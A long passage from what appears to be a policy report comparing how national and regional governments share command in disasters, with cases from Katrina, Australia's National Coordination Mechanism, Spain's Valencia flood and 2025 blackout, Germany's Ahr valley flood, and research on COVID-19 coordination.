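The House inquiry also provides evidence for this second reading. Bill Carwile, the federal coordinating officer in Mississippi, had worked closely during the 2004 hurricanes with Craig Fugate, then Florida's emergency management director and later head of FEMA. The day after Katrina's landfall, Fugate was already sending search and rescue teams into Mississippi in response to verbal requests. Two days later he began shipping water and ice without being sure that anyone had formally requested them. Carwile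 told him he was doing the right thing and promised to deal with the paperwork later. The committee thought such cases showed the value of experienced people with the freedom to commit resources, and of good relationships between federal and state officials.

These two readings conflict less than they seem to. The White House wanted unity of command mainly within the federal government, and accepted that federalism makes every level of government responsible for preparedness. The critics objected mostly to making people in the field wait for Washington. A government could satisfy both by putting its own agencies under one manager and letting that manager's field staff use their judgement.

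If Chertoff had invoked the catastrophic annex during Hurricane Katrina, that single decision would have freed federal staff across the region from the normal request procedure. Because he did not, they switched away from it one by one, without coordination, during the first week. The House committee's main complaints therefore concern decisions that federal officials could have made without any authority over the states. Katrina is good evidence for a stronger and faster national body, but much weaker evidence for letting that body command governors.

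### Sending aid before a request

FEMA had sent help unasked long before Katrina. In 1992 critics attacked its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida. A few weeks later Hurricane Iniki struck the Hawaiian island of Kauai, and FEMA shipped supplies before local officials asked for them. Auditors later judged this response more effective. But FEMA had improvised this approach, and the catastrophic annex of 2004 was meant to turn it into a plan.

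Under the annex, federal officials could speed up the request procedure or, in extreme circumstances, suspend it. They still had to notify and coordinate with the state, but could not let this delay the aid. Most supplies would go to a mobilisation centre near the disaster and stay there until state or local commanders asked for them, although some could go straight to the scene. A national government can therefore send supplies towards a region without waiting for a request and still let commanders there direct their use.

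The Department of Homeland Security later argued that the annex applied only to events with little or no warning, and noted that FEMA had placed supplies near the coast before landfall, to Louisiana's satisfaction. The House committee accepted that this was sensible preparation for an ordinary disaster, but it was not enough for Katrina, because somebody still had to move the supplies to the people who needed them.

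In October 2006 Congress wrote the push approach into the Stafford Act through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act. Once the President has declared an emergency or major disaster, the federal government may send accelerated aid without a specific request where this is necessary to save lives, prevent suffering or limit severe damage. Federal officials must notify the state and coordinate with it as far as practicable, without slowing the aid. A governor normally still has to ask for the declaration, which is a small obstacle when a hurricane is two days away but a larger one if a sudden event has cut off the state government.

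Pushing supplies may also waste millions of dollars by duplicating what has already arrived, or divert resources from places that need them more. These risks make staff reluctant to act without clear instructions, and before Katrina the government had never properly exercised the annex.

Someone must also decide that a catastrophe is happening before the facts are clear. When Cyclone Tracy hit Darwin, Major-General Alan Stretton, who led the federal response, took the loss of contact with several agencies there as a sign of widespread damage. He called hundreds of people back from leave on Christmas Day, knowing that this would spoil their holiday for nothing if the early reports were exaggerated. He later wrote that not waiting for a proper damage assessment had probably saved most of a day.

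For common supplies such as water, Stretton's reasoning seems right, because an unnecessary convoy does far less harm than a day's delay while people are trapped. The reasoning is weaker for ventilators or spare transformers. If the national body sends the only ones available to the wrong place, other people go without.

### Australia's National Coordination Mechanism

Australia has built a standing arrangement for coordinating a national response without commanding it. In the two years before COVID-19, the federal emergency management office ran discussion exercises on catastrophes affecting the whole country. Federal and state officials, charities and large companies took part, and they found that existing committees could not be scaled up enough. The government set up the National Coordination Mechanism on 5 March 2020, according to ANAO's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework*,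 to deal with the effects of the pandemic outside the health system. NEMA's *National Coordination Mechanism*, the Australian agency's own guide, describes how it now works:

1. A federal agency, a state, a company or a charity can ask for a meeting. A senior official at the national agency decides whether to activate the mechanism.
2. The agency invites people whom the crisis affects, people who understand it and people who could do something about it. There is no standing membership. State representatives must have the authority to make decisions for their governments.
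3. The participants share what they know, define the problem and look for indirect consequences.
4. Working in groups by field, such as transport or food, they agree on actions and on who will carry out each one.
5. An operations team at the agency keeps the agreed actions aligned. Matters that officials cannot settle can go to National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the state and territory leaders, or to the federal Cabinet.

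Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (AGCMF), ministers and senior officials keep their existing legal powers during a crisis, and nobody gains new ones at any stage.

The main published account of the mechanism in use is *Coordinating Australia's response to natural disasters and national crises* (The Strategist, 2023), by Buffone and Cameron, officials who ran it. Early in the pandemic, the big supermarkets warned that rules limiting contact between people threatened the grocery supply, because staff who had to stay at home could not fill the shelves. The mechanism brought the companies' evidence to the national committee of senior health officials, which drafted interim guidance. National Cabinet endorsed the guidance, and the states and territories changed their rules in time to keep food available.

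In the grocery case, coordination achieved something that command could not easily have done. The supermarkets knew about the problem, the health officials could judge which changes were safe, and the states had the power to make them. A federal commander would have needed all of that knowledge, expertise and power. PM&C's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*, which summarises an independent inquiry, found that some key industries had no relationship with public health officials before the pandemic. The coordination mechanism therefore probably made a difference, although the supermarkets were large enough that they might eventually have reached the right people themselves.

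In January 2022 floods damaged more than 300 kilometres of railway, along with major highways, and cut the main north–south and east–west freight routes. Federal and state officials met transport companies to work out what would run short. They identified food for Western Australia and water purification chemicals for the eastern states as the two urgent problems. The response included a land bridge for freight between Adelaide and Kalgoorlie, a sea route, and liners that made it safe to carry the chemicals in ordinary shipping containers. Anyone who saw the floods only as a transport problem could easily have missed the threat to drinking water, and spotting such indirect effects is one of the better reasons for having a central unit.

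Buffone and Cameron present the mechanism as a success. Eburn and Gissing's review does not independently confirm this, because it retells the same two cases from Buffone and Cameron's article, and Buffone was a senior official at the agency that commissioned the review. The COVID-19 inquiry, which carries more weight, called the mechanism an "unsung hero" of the pandemic response and counted 23 subjects that its taskforces had covered by November 2022, from aged care to rapid tests. The national auditors found that before the 2024 reforms the number of overlapping crisis committees could confuse officials, but they did not examine how well any response had worked.

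By September 2023 the agency had used the mechanism more than 540 times. One use concerned the effect of a new Apple emergency-call feature on phone services, so the total is better evidence that officials find the mechanism convenient than that it would work in a catastrophe. During both the grocery scare and the rail cuts, the telephones worked, the companies were still operating and every state government could send someone to a meeting. After a week without electricity across several states, the same people might be unable to talk to one another. Satellite phones and agreed meeting places would help, but the published cases do not show whether the mechanism would keep working in those conditions.

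Governments also do not always act on what they agree at a meeting. Shipping Australia's *Federal COVID inquiry highlights government flaws in handling supply chain issues* (2024) reports the inquiry's finding that, after decisions were made in the mechanism, states and territories sometimes separately consulted different people and then chose another course. An agreed national code on moving freight across internal borders became inconsistent in a similar way. Shipping Australia represents shipping companies, which suffered from the differing rules, but here it is quoting the inquiry.

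### Waste, inexperience and rival claims

Giving people near the event more freedom also has drawbacks. After Katrina, GAO found that strictly following normal procedures had delayed vital supplies in some cases, while suspending controls had led to waste and mismanagement in others. A national body can reduce this conflict between speed and control before a catastrophe by agreeing prices with suppliers and deciding which checks staff may postpone. It probably cannot remove the conflict, since many checks that prevent fraud take time.

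Local leaders may also lack the training for decisions of this size. Herman Leonard and Arnold Howitt, whom Eburn and Gissing cite in support of central coordination, raise this as a risk of relying on local judgement. Most mayors will never manage a catastrophe, so they cannot learn from experience. Exercises can help, and so can experienced national staff who advise a local leader without taking over. Central command is not a reliable solution to local inexperience, because national bodies can also run short of experience, as FEMA did in 2017.

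Allocating scarce supplies is the hardest problem for a body that can only coordinate. Suppose a solar storm destroys large transformers in three states. Each state asks for 20 replacements, and the country has 30. Engineers in each state know their own needs but cannot easily compare them with needs elsewhere, and each state has a reason to overstate them. Better information might show that some requests were too high, but if all 60 are needed, somebody has to decide which states get fewer than they need.

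Eburn and Gissing hold that the centre should set priorities between jurisdictions but should not override local decision-makers. These principles can conflict when supplies run short. If the national government owns scarce transformers, for example, it can have its own staff send them where it likes without giving orders to any state official. If states or companies own them, it needs either the owners' consent or a legal power to take them.

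States may quickly withdraw their cooperation once a crisis begins. During the influenza pandemic that followed the First World War, the Australian states tried to cooperate on borders and quarantine but fell into disputes, and each imposed its own policy. Governments would probably agree more easily on how to share scarce supplies before a crisis, when none of them knows which will run short. A central unit could draft the rules and test them in exercises. But a state that has promised to give up its spare transformers may still refuse when its own hospitals have lost power, and a central unit with no authority to command it could do little except ask again.

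## Who decides when the national government takes over?

A national government with the power to take command of an emergency still has to decide when to use it. An escalation trigger is the condition or decision that moves responsibility for an emergency to a higher level of government. In Spain, for example, the interior minister may take command of regional and local services even without the region's consent. In October 2024 the minister left the region of Valencia in charge of the response to a catastrophic flood. Six months later he took command in eight regions during a blackout that killed far fewer people.

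### Four kinds of trigger

A regional leader, a national minister or a parliament can decide when the national government takes over, or the takeover can happen automatically at a threshold set in advance. Each arrangement can fail when information arrives late or when the regional and national governments distrust each other.

| Trigger | Example | If information is late | If politics is hostile |
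|---|---|---|---|
| Regional request | A US governor's request for a major disaster declaration | The worst-hit region may not know what it needs, or may be unable to ask | A leader may refuse to admit failure, or may ask early to pass on the blame |
| National discretion | A declaration by Spain's interior minister | The capital may wait for local officials to confirm what they cannot yet see | Taking over looks like an attack on a rival, and staying out looks like neglect |
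| Fixed threshold | Germany's "emergency brake" of 2021, which imposed national COVID-19 rules in districts above a set infection rate | Figures lag behind events, and instruments break | Regions may dispute or delay the figures |
| Vote of parliament | Germany's state of defence | Members may not be able to meet in time | A minority can block the vote if the law requires a large majority |

A fixed threshold lets the national government take over without anyone having to admit failure or accuse someone else of it. But somebody has to choose the number beforehand, which is only possible for hazards that people already measure, such as floods but not cyberattacks. A threshold based on damage will usually be crossed too late to prevent much of it, while one based on forecasts will produce many false alarms.

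A parliamentary vote gives a takeover the most legitimacy, but it is slow. Germany's constitution partly solves this. A state of defence normally needs a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, but if an armed attack has begun and the federal bodies cannot decide at once, it counts as declared from the moment the attack started. In Spain, the cabinet can declare a "state of alarm", the constitutional emergency used for COVID-19, for up to 15 days, and only an extension needs the approval of the lower house. Letting the cabinet act first and parliament vote later seems sensible for a sudden catastrophe, because delay does the most harm at the start and abuse of power becomes a greater worry as time passes.

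### Spain's 2015 law and its four emergency levels

Spain's Law 17/2015 created a national civil protection system that combines a regional request with national discretion. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo Janini, a constitutional lawyer at the Autonomous University of Madrid, explains how it works in an article on three recent disasters (Quadra-Salcedo Janini (2025), in *La dirección y la coordinación de las emergencias de protección civil*). Emergencies have four levels:

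- **Level 0:** there is little or no damage, and the local or regional authority monitors the situation.
- **Level 1:** the authority in charge can cope with its own resources and those its plan assigns to it.
- **Level 2:** the region commands, and it can ask other governments for resources outside its plan.
- **Level 3:** the emergency is "of national interest", and the interior minister commands.

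The law, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2015), gives three grounds for level 3. The first is an emergency that requires a state of alarm or one of the two stronger constitutional emergencies. The second is an emergency that affects several regions and needs both coordination and resources from beyond them. The third is an emergency whose actual or foreseeable size calls for national direction. This third ground can cover a disaster in a single region, and the word "foreseeable" lets the minister act before the damage occurs.

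The minister can declare level 3 at the request of a region or of the national government's delegate there, or on the minister's own initiative. A minister acting without a request must first inform the region, by means that do not slow the response, but does not need its agreement. In 2016, Catalonia's government challenged the article containing these rules in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it invaded the region's exclusive power over civil protection (BOE, 2017). The article was still in force in 2025, when the minister used it for the first time.

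A region can get national help below level 3. The national government must make its available staff and equipment accessible at lower levels too, and soldiers and national police then work under whoever commands the emergency, often a regional official. The BOE's *Plan Estatal General de Emergencias de Protección Civil* (2020) is therefore meant both to support other governments and to direct them in an emergency of national interest. When the national government takes over, it also commands regional and local services and can demand help from regions that the disaster has not touched.

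A takeover also shifts liability to the national government. At the lower levels, the government that directs the response is liable for harm that national forces cause while helping. A national government therefore has a legal as well as a political reason to send troops but leave the region in charge, while a region that expects the response to go badly has a reason to ask for a takeover.

Quadra-Salcedo Janini concludes that the choice between regional and national command is largely political. The grounds for national command are so broad that a court would rarely overturn the minister's decision. This allows a fast and flexible takeover, but it also means that nobody is required to order one.

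### Valencia, October 2024: the region keeps control

Spaniards call the storm of 29 October 2024 a *dana*, after the Spanish abbreviation for an isolated pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere that can bring torrential rain. The day went roughly as follows:

- Shortly after 7:30, the national weather agency issued a red warning, its highest, for part of Valencia province.
- During the day the regional government declared level 2, first for some districts and later for the whole province. It also asked for the Military Emergencies Unit, a request that normally passes through three national offices, although Sevilla Molina and colleagues learned that regions often phone the unit beforehand so that it can get ready.
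- At about 17:00 the joint coordination centre met, with regional and national officials present.
- At 18:43 the national river authority emailed the region about an enormous flow in the Poyo ravine, which runs through the towns south of the city of Valencia. It had sent no message about the ravine for two and a half hours.
- At 20:11 the region sent an alert to mobile phones.

During the floods in eastern Spain, the alert came more than twelve hours after the red warning, when water was already running through several towns. Quadra-Salcedo Janini puts the number of deaths at 235, while a later report, *La jueza de la dana cierra el curso judicial* (Marco, 2026), gives 231. Counts vary partly because some people died in neighbouring regions.

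Three officials could have acted to move command to a higher level, but none did. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge, could have proposed that the regional cabinet ask for level 3. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, could have declared a "catastrophic emergency" under Valencian law and taken command himself. The national interior minister could have taken over that same day without a request. The national government's delegate sat with Pradas on the committee managing the response.

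The two governments have blamed each other ever since. Mazón accused the river authority of leaving the region without information during the crucial hours. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said the region should ask for more resources if it needed them, and defended leaving command with the administration that knew the area. Both arguments have some merit. The region depended on a national agency for data about the ravine, but it also had the red warning, and it was responsible for sending the alert.

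Most of the courts' findings concern the region. An investigating judge is examining the conduct of Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, then her deputy for emergencies. In September 2026 the judge rejected appeals by both (Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *La jutgessa rebutja els recursos de Pradas i Argüeso* (2026)). She had also held that the account Mazón gave in his own defence incriminated Pradas (Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *La jutgessa sosté que la “tesi exculpatòria” de Mazón inculpa Pradas* (2026)).

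In October the investigating judge found "clear signs" that the deaths in La Torre, a district on the southern edge of the city, were avoidable (Europa Press, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes*, 2026). According to Barrionuevo's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026), she reasoned that a message telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives. Her finding is not a verdict. Mazón, who is no longer president, sits in the regional parliament, so only a higher court may investigate him. Two years after the flood he was taking part in the case as "a kind of potential suspect" (Marco, *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, 2026).

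If the judge is right about La Torre, the most valuable act that afternoon was sending one text message. A national commander might have sent it earlier, but would have worked from the same forecasts, and the national government's own river authority had failed to report on the ravine. Quadra-Salcedo Janini thinks the outcome depended more on the skill of the people in charge than on which government they worked for. That is probably true of this decision, but the level of government can still matter, because a minister may have the power to compel other regions to send crews, which even a very able regional official lacks.

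In Valencia, two governments could each trigger a takeover, and this seems to have given each a reason to wait for the other, even though it should also have made a takeover more likely. Australian governments similarly each expected the other to lead on catastrophic risks.

### April 2025: eight regions ask the state to take charge

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power failed without warning across mainland Spain and Portugal. The Spanish government declared an "electricity crisis" under its plan for risks to the power system. In an early statement published by La Moncloa (2025), the prime minister's office, Sánchez said that Andalusia, Extremadura and Madrid had asked for level 3 and that the government accepted their requests.

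*Orden INT/399/2025, de 28 de abril* (BOE, 2025) put the interior minister in command in those three regions and in La Rioja and Murcia. A second order the same day added Castilla-La Mancha, Galicia and Valencia (BOE, 2025). This was Spain's first emergency of national interest.

According to the Gobierno de Castilla-La Mancha (2025), the national emergency centre emailed every region to ask whether it wanted level 3, and Castilla-La Mancha said yes. Such an email is a simple way to improve a request-based trigger, because a regional leader who would hesitate to ask for help may find it easier to accept an offer made to every region.

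Party rivalry did not prevent the requests either. The conservative People's Party governed seven of the eight regions, and its Socialist rivals led the national government. Quadra-Salcedo Janini links the requests to the criticism of how Valencia had handled the flood. A region might have learned from this to escalate early, or only that it is safer for someone else to be in charge, and either lesson would lead to the same request.

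The power had failed everywhere on the mainland, but the national government took command only in the regions that asked it to. Seven mainland regions, including Catalonia and the Basque Country, did not ask and kept command. This did little visible harm in a blackout lasting one day. In a failure lasting weeks, the minister might need fuel from a region that had kept command. The law would let him demand it, but the two governments would have had no practice in working that way.

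National command was also looser than the order suggests. Castilla-La Mancha decided on the evening of the blackout to suspend classes the next day, and kept to its decision although the national government had said that schools could open. The region reported that the education ministry "understood and respected" its decision. By contrast, the interior minister used his powers to order schools in Madrid and Extremadura to resume teaching on 30 April.

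Electricity returned fairly quickly. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, reports that 55 percent of supply was back by 22:55, although some areas waited up to 16 hours, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. On 29 April, with 99 percent of demand restored, the minister ended level 3 in six regions at their request (BOE's *Orden INT/409/2025, de 29 de abril* (2025)). Extremadura and Madrid followed a day later, after telling the national centre that their public services were back to normal (BOE (2025)). Returning control to the regions, which critics of central command often worry about, took two days and caused no dispute.

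*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports seven confirmed deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. The true number may be higher, because such counts can miss deaths caused by a failed oxygen machine or a delayed ambulance. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared deaths in Spain over three days with the number expected. They estimated 147 extra deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −35 to 330, so the total could be due to chance. Among people aged 65 to 84, they found 94 extra deaths, with an interval from 63 to 125, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

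None of this shows that the takeover saved lives. Engineers at the grid operator Red Eléctrica and the power companies restored the supply, and they would have done so at level 2. So the inquiries have dealt with the grid and hardly at all with who was in command. A 49-member expert panel, whose report was published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), blamed a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control and power plants disconnecting. In September 2026 a parliamentary inquiry was still hearing witnesses (Europa Press, *La comisión del Congreso que investiga el apagón recibe al 'número dos'*, 2026). That month the state secretary for energy suggested that companies with an interest in blocking a new voltage-control rule had held it up for years (Vélez, *El Gobierno atribuye el retraso de la CNMC en la norma clave*, 2026).

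The forest fires of August 2025, which burned more than 358,000 hectares that month, are a useful third case because they lasted for days and gave regions plenty of time to ask for national command. Galicia and Extremadura, which had both asked for it in the blackout, did not ask this time, and neither did Castilla y León. They quarrelled with the national government over whether it had sent enough aircraft and crews. Regions have their own fire services but cannot restart a power grid, so they may prefer to keep command of emergencies they know how to handle. They may also be more willing to hand over an emergency that nobody can blame on them.

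### The Ahr valley, July 2021: the Land takes over three days later

The same problem arose one level down in Germany, where the head of a rural district normally leads the response to a disaster. On 14 July 2021, heavy rain flooded the narrow Ahr valley in the Land of Rhineland-Palatinate, and at least 135 people died there.

The Land's environment agency issued its highest flood warning for the river at 17:17. The district of Ahrweiler declared its own highest alarm level only after 23:00, nearly six hours later, and then told people living within 50 metres of the river to leave. Between the two alerts, the predicted peak at the village of Altenahr fell in the early evening from more than five metres to about four, then rose to almost seven. The flood destroyed the gauge there, which stopped transmitting at around 20:45, so an automatic trigger tied to it would have had to fire before then.

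There was still time to act downstream. Twelve residents of a home for disabled people in Sinzig, near the mouth of the river, drowned in the early hours of 15 July, long after the water had wrecked villages higher up. The Land's interior minister had visited the district's operations room early on the evening of 14 July and left without taking charge. The Land took command on 17 July, when the work was clearing debris, restoring supplies and looking for the missing.

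A committee of inquiry of the Land parliament reported in 2024. Its majority, from the parties governing the Land, held the head of the district mainly responsible because he had left the running of the response to his fire inspector. His own party, the Christian Democrats, was in opposition in the Land and put much more of the blame on the Land government. Each side found most fault with the level of government that its opponents ran. Either could still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to the timeline than to the conclusions.

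In April 2024, prosecutors in Koblenz closed their case against the head of the district because they could not establish with enough certainty that earlier action by him would have saved particular lives. The Spanish judge has taken a different view of the deaths in La Torre, though her case is at an earlier stage and the facts differ. Whether earlier action would have saved lives is hard to establish in both countries, because it depends on how thousands of people would have responded to a warning they never received.

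### When is an early takeover worth it?

In all three emergencies, somebody had to decide before knowing how bad things would get. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on.

Suppose a storm is approaching and the national government has three options. It can wait. It can send crews and advisers while the region stays in command. Or it can take over at once. With probability p the storm becomes a catastrophe that the region cannot manage. In that case, waiting costs €500 million in additional deaths and damage, compared with taking over at once, and sending support avoids four fifths of that loss. If the storm turns out to be ordinary, an unneeded takeover costs €20 million in confusion, idle troops and damaged relations, and unneeded support costs €2 million. The expected costs, in millions of euros, are:

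| Chance of catastrophe | Wait | Send support | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15.0 | 4.9 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 50.0 | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| 30% | 150.0 | 31.4 | 14.0 |

Taking over is better than waiting when 500p > 20(1 − p), where p is the probability that the takeover proves necessary. This is true whenever p is above about 4 percent. At 10 percent, nine takeovers in ten would prove unnecessary and the minister who ordered them would look foolish, but the decision to take over would still be right. Over ten such storms, the government would waste €180 million on average and avoid €500 million of losses.

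Sending support does even better at 10 percent, because it captures most of the benefit and has little downside when nobody needs it. A full takeover is the best option only above about 15 percent. These results favour a law like Spain's, which lets national forces help without changing who commands, and they suggest that the first step in escalation should be easy.

The result is especially sensitive to how much better a national commander would do than the region. If the commander would do only slightly better, so that waiting costs €100 million in a catastrophe instead of €500 million, a takeover beats waiting only if p is above about 17 percent. If the minister would do worse than the region, a takeover is never right. Quadra-Salcedo Janini's point about skill matters here because a government that has never practised commanding another government's services should expect a smaller gain.

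The example also treats each storm separately, but frequent takeovers would probably lead regions to prepare less, as generous disaster aid may already do, and the public might stop believing warnings. However, a takeover that lasts six hours and ends quietly may cost far less than €20 million. The blackout suggests that such an ending is possible, at least when the regions have asked for the takeover.

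Ministers have a personal reason to set their own threshold for a takeover too high, because they would clearly be to blame for a needless one but would share the blame for waiting. One remedy is to fix the point at which a minister must decide, while leaving the takeover itself to the minister's judgement. For example, the minister could be required to choose a level within an hour of a red warning and record the reasons. In Valencia, that would have forced a decision in the morning. The minister might still have left the region in charge, but he would have had to ask whether it was ready to send an alert.

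### What Spain has changed since

Spain has concentrated on improving its plans. On 24 March 2026 the National Civil Protection Council, in which the national government meets the regions and municipalities, unanimously approved four planning directives, covering floods, forest fires, severe weather, and accidents involving dangerous goods on roads and railways. The cabinet approved the severe weather directive on 21 April (BOE's *Resolución de 23 de abril de 2026, de la Subsecretaría* (2026)).

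That directive sets minimum standards for the plans that the national government and the regions must write. Each region must identify which kinds of severe weather threaten it, at least municipality by municipality, and consider several striking at once. The municipalities most at risk need their own plans. The directive also standardises how agencies pass on weather warnings and how regions request help from the national government or each other. These are sensible responses to what went wrong in Valencia, where the warning did not reach people in time. However, the cabinet specified that the measures must not increase staffing or pay, so a region that lacked people to watch the rivers at night will have to find them within its existing budget.

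The unanimous vote is encouraging in itself, because governments of rival parties that had argued bitterly over the flood and the fires agreed on common standards 17 months after the flood. As elsewhere, governments seem to agree more easily on how to plan than on who failed.

The directives do not change who may declare level 3, because the 2015 law sets this and a planning directive cannot amend it. The minister is still free to decide whether to declare it, and the regions can still choose whether to request it. None of the four directives covers power failures, and the law does not list them among the risks that need special plans. Spain covers them in a separate electricity crisis plan required by European law. Spain should have published a new version in January 2026, and on 1 October the European Commission opened proceedings because it had not (RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España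 por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026)).

Later that month Spain's competition regulator, which also oversees energy, criticised Red Eléctrica for poor coordination during the blackout. It wants the company to monitor the power stations that restart the grid more closely, and it warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restart procedure (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). In a longer blackout, an interior minister who took command of every region would still depend on that procedure.

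## What did COVID-19 show about coordination between levels of government?

COVID-19 hit nearly every country at almost the same time and lasted for years, whereas the blackout in Spain lasted about a day and most deaths in the Valencia and Ahr valley floods occurred within hours. The pandemic therefore offers the largest available comparison of how national governments and regions work together in a catastrophe. But the comparison is hard to interpret because countries differed in much more than their structure of government.

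### Why the comparison is hard to read

Australia had few infections when it closed its external borders in March 2020, while Italy discovered its outbreak after the virus had spread in the north. Countries also differed in the age of their people, the state of their hospitals and public trust in official advice. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, point out that there are too many plausible explanations to fit into one statistical model. They used Bayesian model averaging, which runs many models with different combinations of explanations and gives more weight to the better ones. Their results suggest that the rule of law was a key factor and that rainfall and sea borders probably mattered too. Since Australia is both a federation and an island, anyone who simply compares it with France could mistake an effect of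 geography for an effect of federalism.

Spain's national government took control under a state of alarm in March 2020. By the autumn it had realised it needed the regions' powers and cooperation, and moved to a more decentralised approach.

Researchers do not even agree on which countries coordinated. Kleider and Toubeau (2026), in *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?*, sorted 13 countries into three types. In "coordination", regions keep their own powers and help to shape a national response. In "centralisation", the national government takes control. In "non-coordination", regions set their own policies without national influence. Guderjan, Kölling and Schnabel, in *Multilevel Crisis Management*, a 2023 review, report a similar three-way grouping from earlier comparisons. The two schemes agree on Germany and the United States but differ on several other countries:

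| Country | Kleider and Toubeau, for 2020 | Grouping in Guderjan and colleagues' review |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Coordination | Strong coordination |
| United States | Non-coordination | Each level acting alone |
| Canada | Non-coordination | Strong coordination |
| United Kingdom | Non-coordination | Central command |
| Belgium | Coordination, then centralisation, then coordination again | Each level acting alone |
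| Switzerland | Coordination, then centralisation | Strong coordination after the first wave |

The review's list puts India in two groups. Some of these differences probably depend on which measures researchers look at. The UK government paid wage subsidies across the country while Scotland decided when its pubs could open, so both descriptions of the United Kingdom are partly right. Any claim that "coordinated" countries did better depends on how researchers classify each country.

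### What made governments coordinate?

Most federations have councils in which national and regional leaders or ministers meet, and one might expect strong councils to produce close coordination. *Explaining Intergovernmental Coordination during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Schnabel and Hegele, 2021) examined whether they did in Australia, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. For each country, it looked at whether governments coordinated when introducing restrictions, easing them and buying medical supplies, and whether they did so vertically (between the national government and the regions) or horizontally (among the regions).

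Governments were more likely to coordinate when they shared legal responsibility, when the outbreak put them under high pressure, and when a measure redistributed resources. A strong intergovernmental council was not enough on its own. These conditions probably mattered because two levels of government that each hold part of a power need each other to use it fully, delay in a fast-growing outbreak harms everyone, and moving money or ventilators between regions normally requires some agreement on who gives and who receives. A council that worked well when its members closed schools could therefore work badly when they reopened them.

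All four countries are rich federations that had councils of some kind. The study is good evidence that a strong council is not enough, but it provides little evidence about what happens in a country without one.

Kleider and Toubeau covered more countries, including unitary ones such as France and Japan, and divided 2020 into four periods, which gave them 52 observations. They used a method called fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. Each observation gets a score from 0 to 1 for the outcome (y), such as coordination, and for each condition that might explain it (x). If a condition is necessary, the outcome should never score much higher than the condition does. The researchers measure this with a consistency score:

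consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Suppose one country scores 0.8 for coordination and 0.9 for some condition, and another scores 0.6 and 0.3. The lower scores for each country are 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. Dividing by the total coordination score of 1.4 gives 0.79. By convention, a condition counts as necessary at 0.9 or above. This one falls short because the second country coordinated without much of it.

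The condition that mattered most for coordination was "shared rule", meaning that regions have a say in national decisions, for example through an upper house or regular meetings with the national government. It scored 0.904 when Kleider and Toubeau compared coordination with centralisation from March 2020 onwards, but 0.873 when they included January and February, and 0.842 when they compared coordination with non-coordination from March onwards. Shared rule passed only one of four such tests, and that one narrowly, so their conclusion that coordination in a crisis "cannot happen without shared-rule" is too strong.

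The result for party politics is much clearer. An expert survey had placed parties on a scale from keeping the economy open to containing the virus. Disagreement between the national and regional governments on this scale scored 0.940 as a necessary condition for non-coordination. It did not always prevent coordination, as the main patterns show:

- **Germany and Austria** coordinated throughout 2020. Their regions had strong powers and a say in national decisions, and the governing parties mostly agreed.
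- **Australia** also coordinated, although its governments were further apart on the virus. It had only eight states and territories to bring together, and none of them had a strong separate national identity.
- **Italy** centralised from March. Its regions ran the health service, but it had no established way of negotiating with about 20 of them during a severe outbreak.
- **The United States** did not coordinate. The parties disagreed sharply and there were 50 states to bring together.
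- **Canada and the United Kingdom** had few governments to bring together, but they lacked strong shared institutions, and their governing parties disagreed.

Several of these patterns rest on one or two countries, so they are more useful for describing what happened than for predicting what another country would do. Switzerland does not fit them, because its national government took control during the outbreak despite shared institutions and broad agreement between parties. Shared rule still seemed to make it easier to change course. Spain and Belgium centralised when infections were rising fast and returned to coordination by the end of the year, while France stayed centralised.

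Kleider and Toubeau also tested Oates's argument that national governments should take on problems with large spillovers. They measured the risk of spillovers by combining the virus's reproduction rate with population density, and found that this risk was not a necessary condition for coordination. The finding is weak evidence against Oates, whose theorem concerns what governments should do rather than what they will do. National density is also a poor measure for Australia, where most people live in a few large cities and the rest of the country is nearly empty.

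*Explaining Intergovernmental Conflict in the COVID-19 Crisis* (Lecours, Béland and colleagues, 2021) reports more open conflict between governments in the United States than in Canada or Australia. It attributes this partly to the presidential system, which gives a populist outsider an opening that a parliamentary system does not. This cause is also structural, but emergency planners cannot change it.

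### Did coordination lead to better results?

Kleider and Toubeau explain which type of response a country chose, but leave open whether it worked. Guderjan, Kölling and Schnabel examined that question in a 2026 article in *Publius*, a journal of federalism, by comparing economic and social measures, such as wage subsidies and aid to businesses, in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

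Their project's dataset, *Intergovernmental Coordination, Accountability, Efficacy and Effectiveness of Economic and Social Policy Responses* (2024), covers 23 measures. Country experts judged each one on three qualities:

- **accountability:** whether parliament debated and voted on it, and whether anyone planned to evaluate it;
- **efficacy:** whether it started on time, reached the people it was for, avoided errors and fraud, and was distributed sensibly across the country;
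- **effectiveness:** whether it met its goals, and did so lastingly and in all regions.

Across all six countries, strongly coordinated measures did no better than uncoordinated ones, but in the decentralised countries weak coordination was associated with less successful responses. *Economic and social responses to COVID-19 in European multilevel systems*, the researchers' own summary, reports that Germany's government adopted its main programmes in close cooperation with the Länder and that these worked well. In Italy and the United Kingdom, where consultation was limited, measures were less efficient and effective. In France and Poland, the lack of coordination made no visible difference because the national government could deliver the aid itself.

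A national ministry that pays firms directly can do without a region's advice, but if regional officials have to process the applications, the ministry will probably get its timetable wrong unless it has asked them how long this takes.

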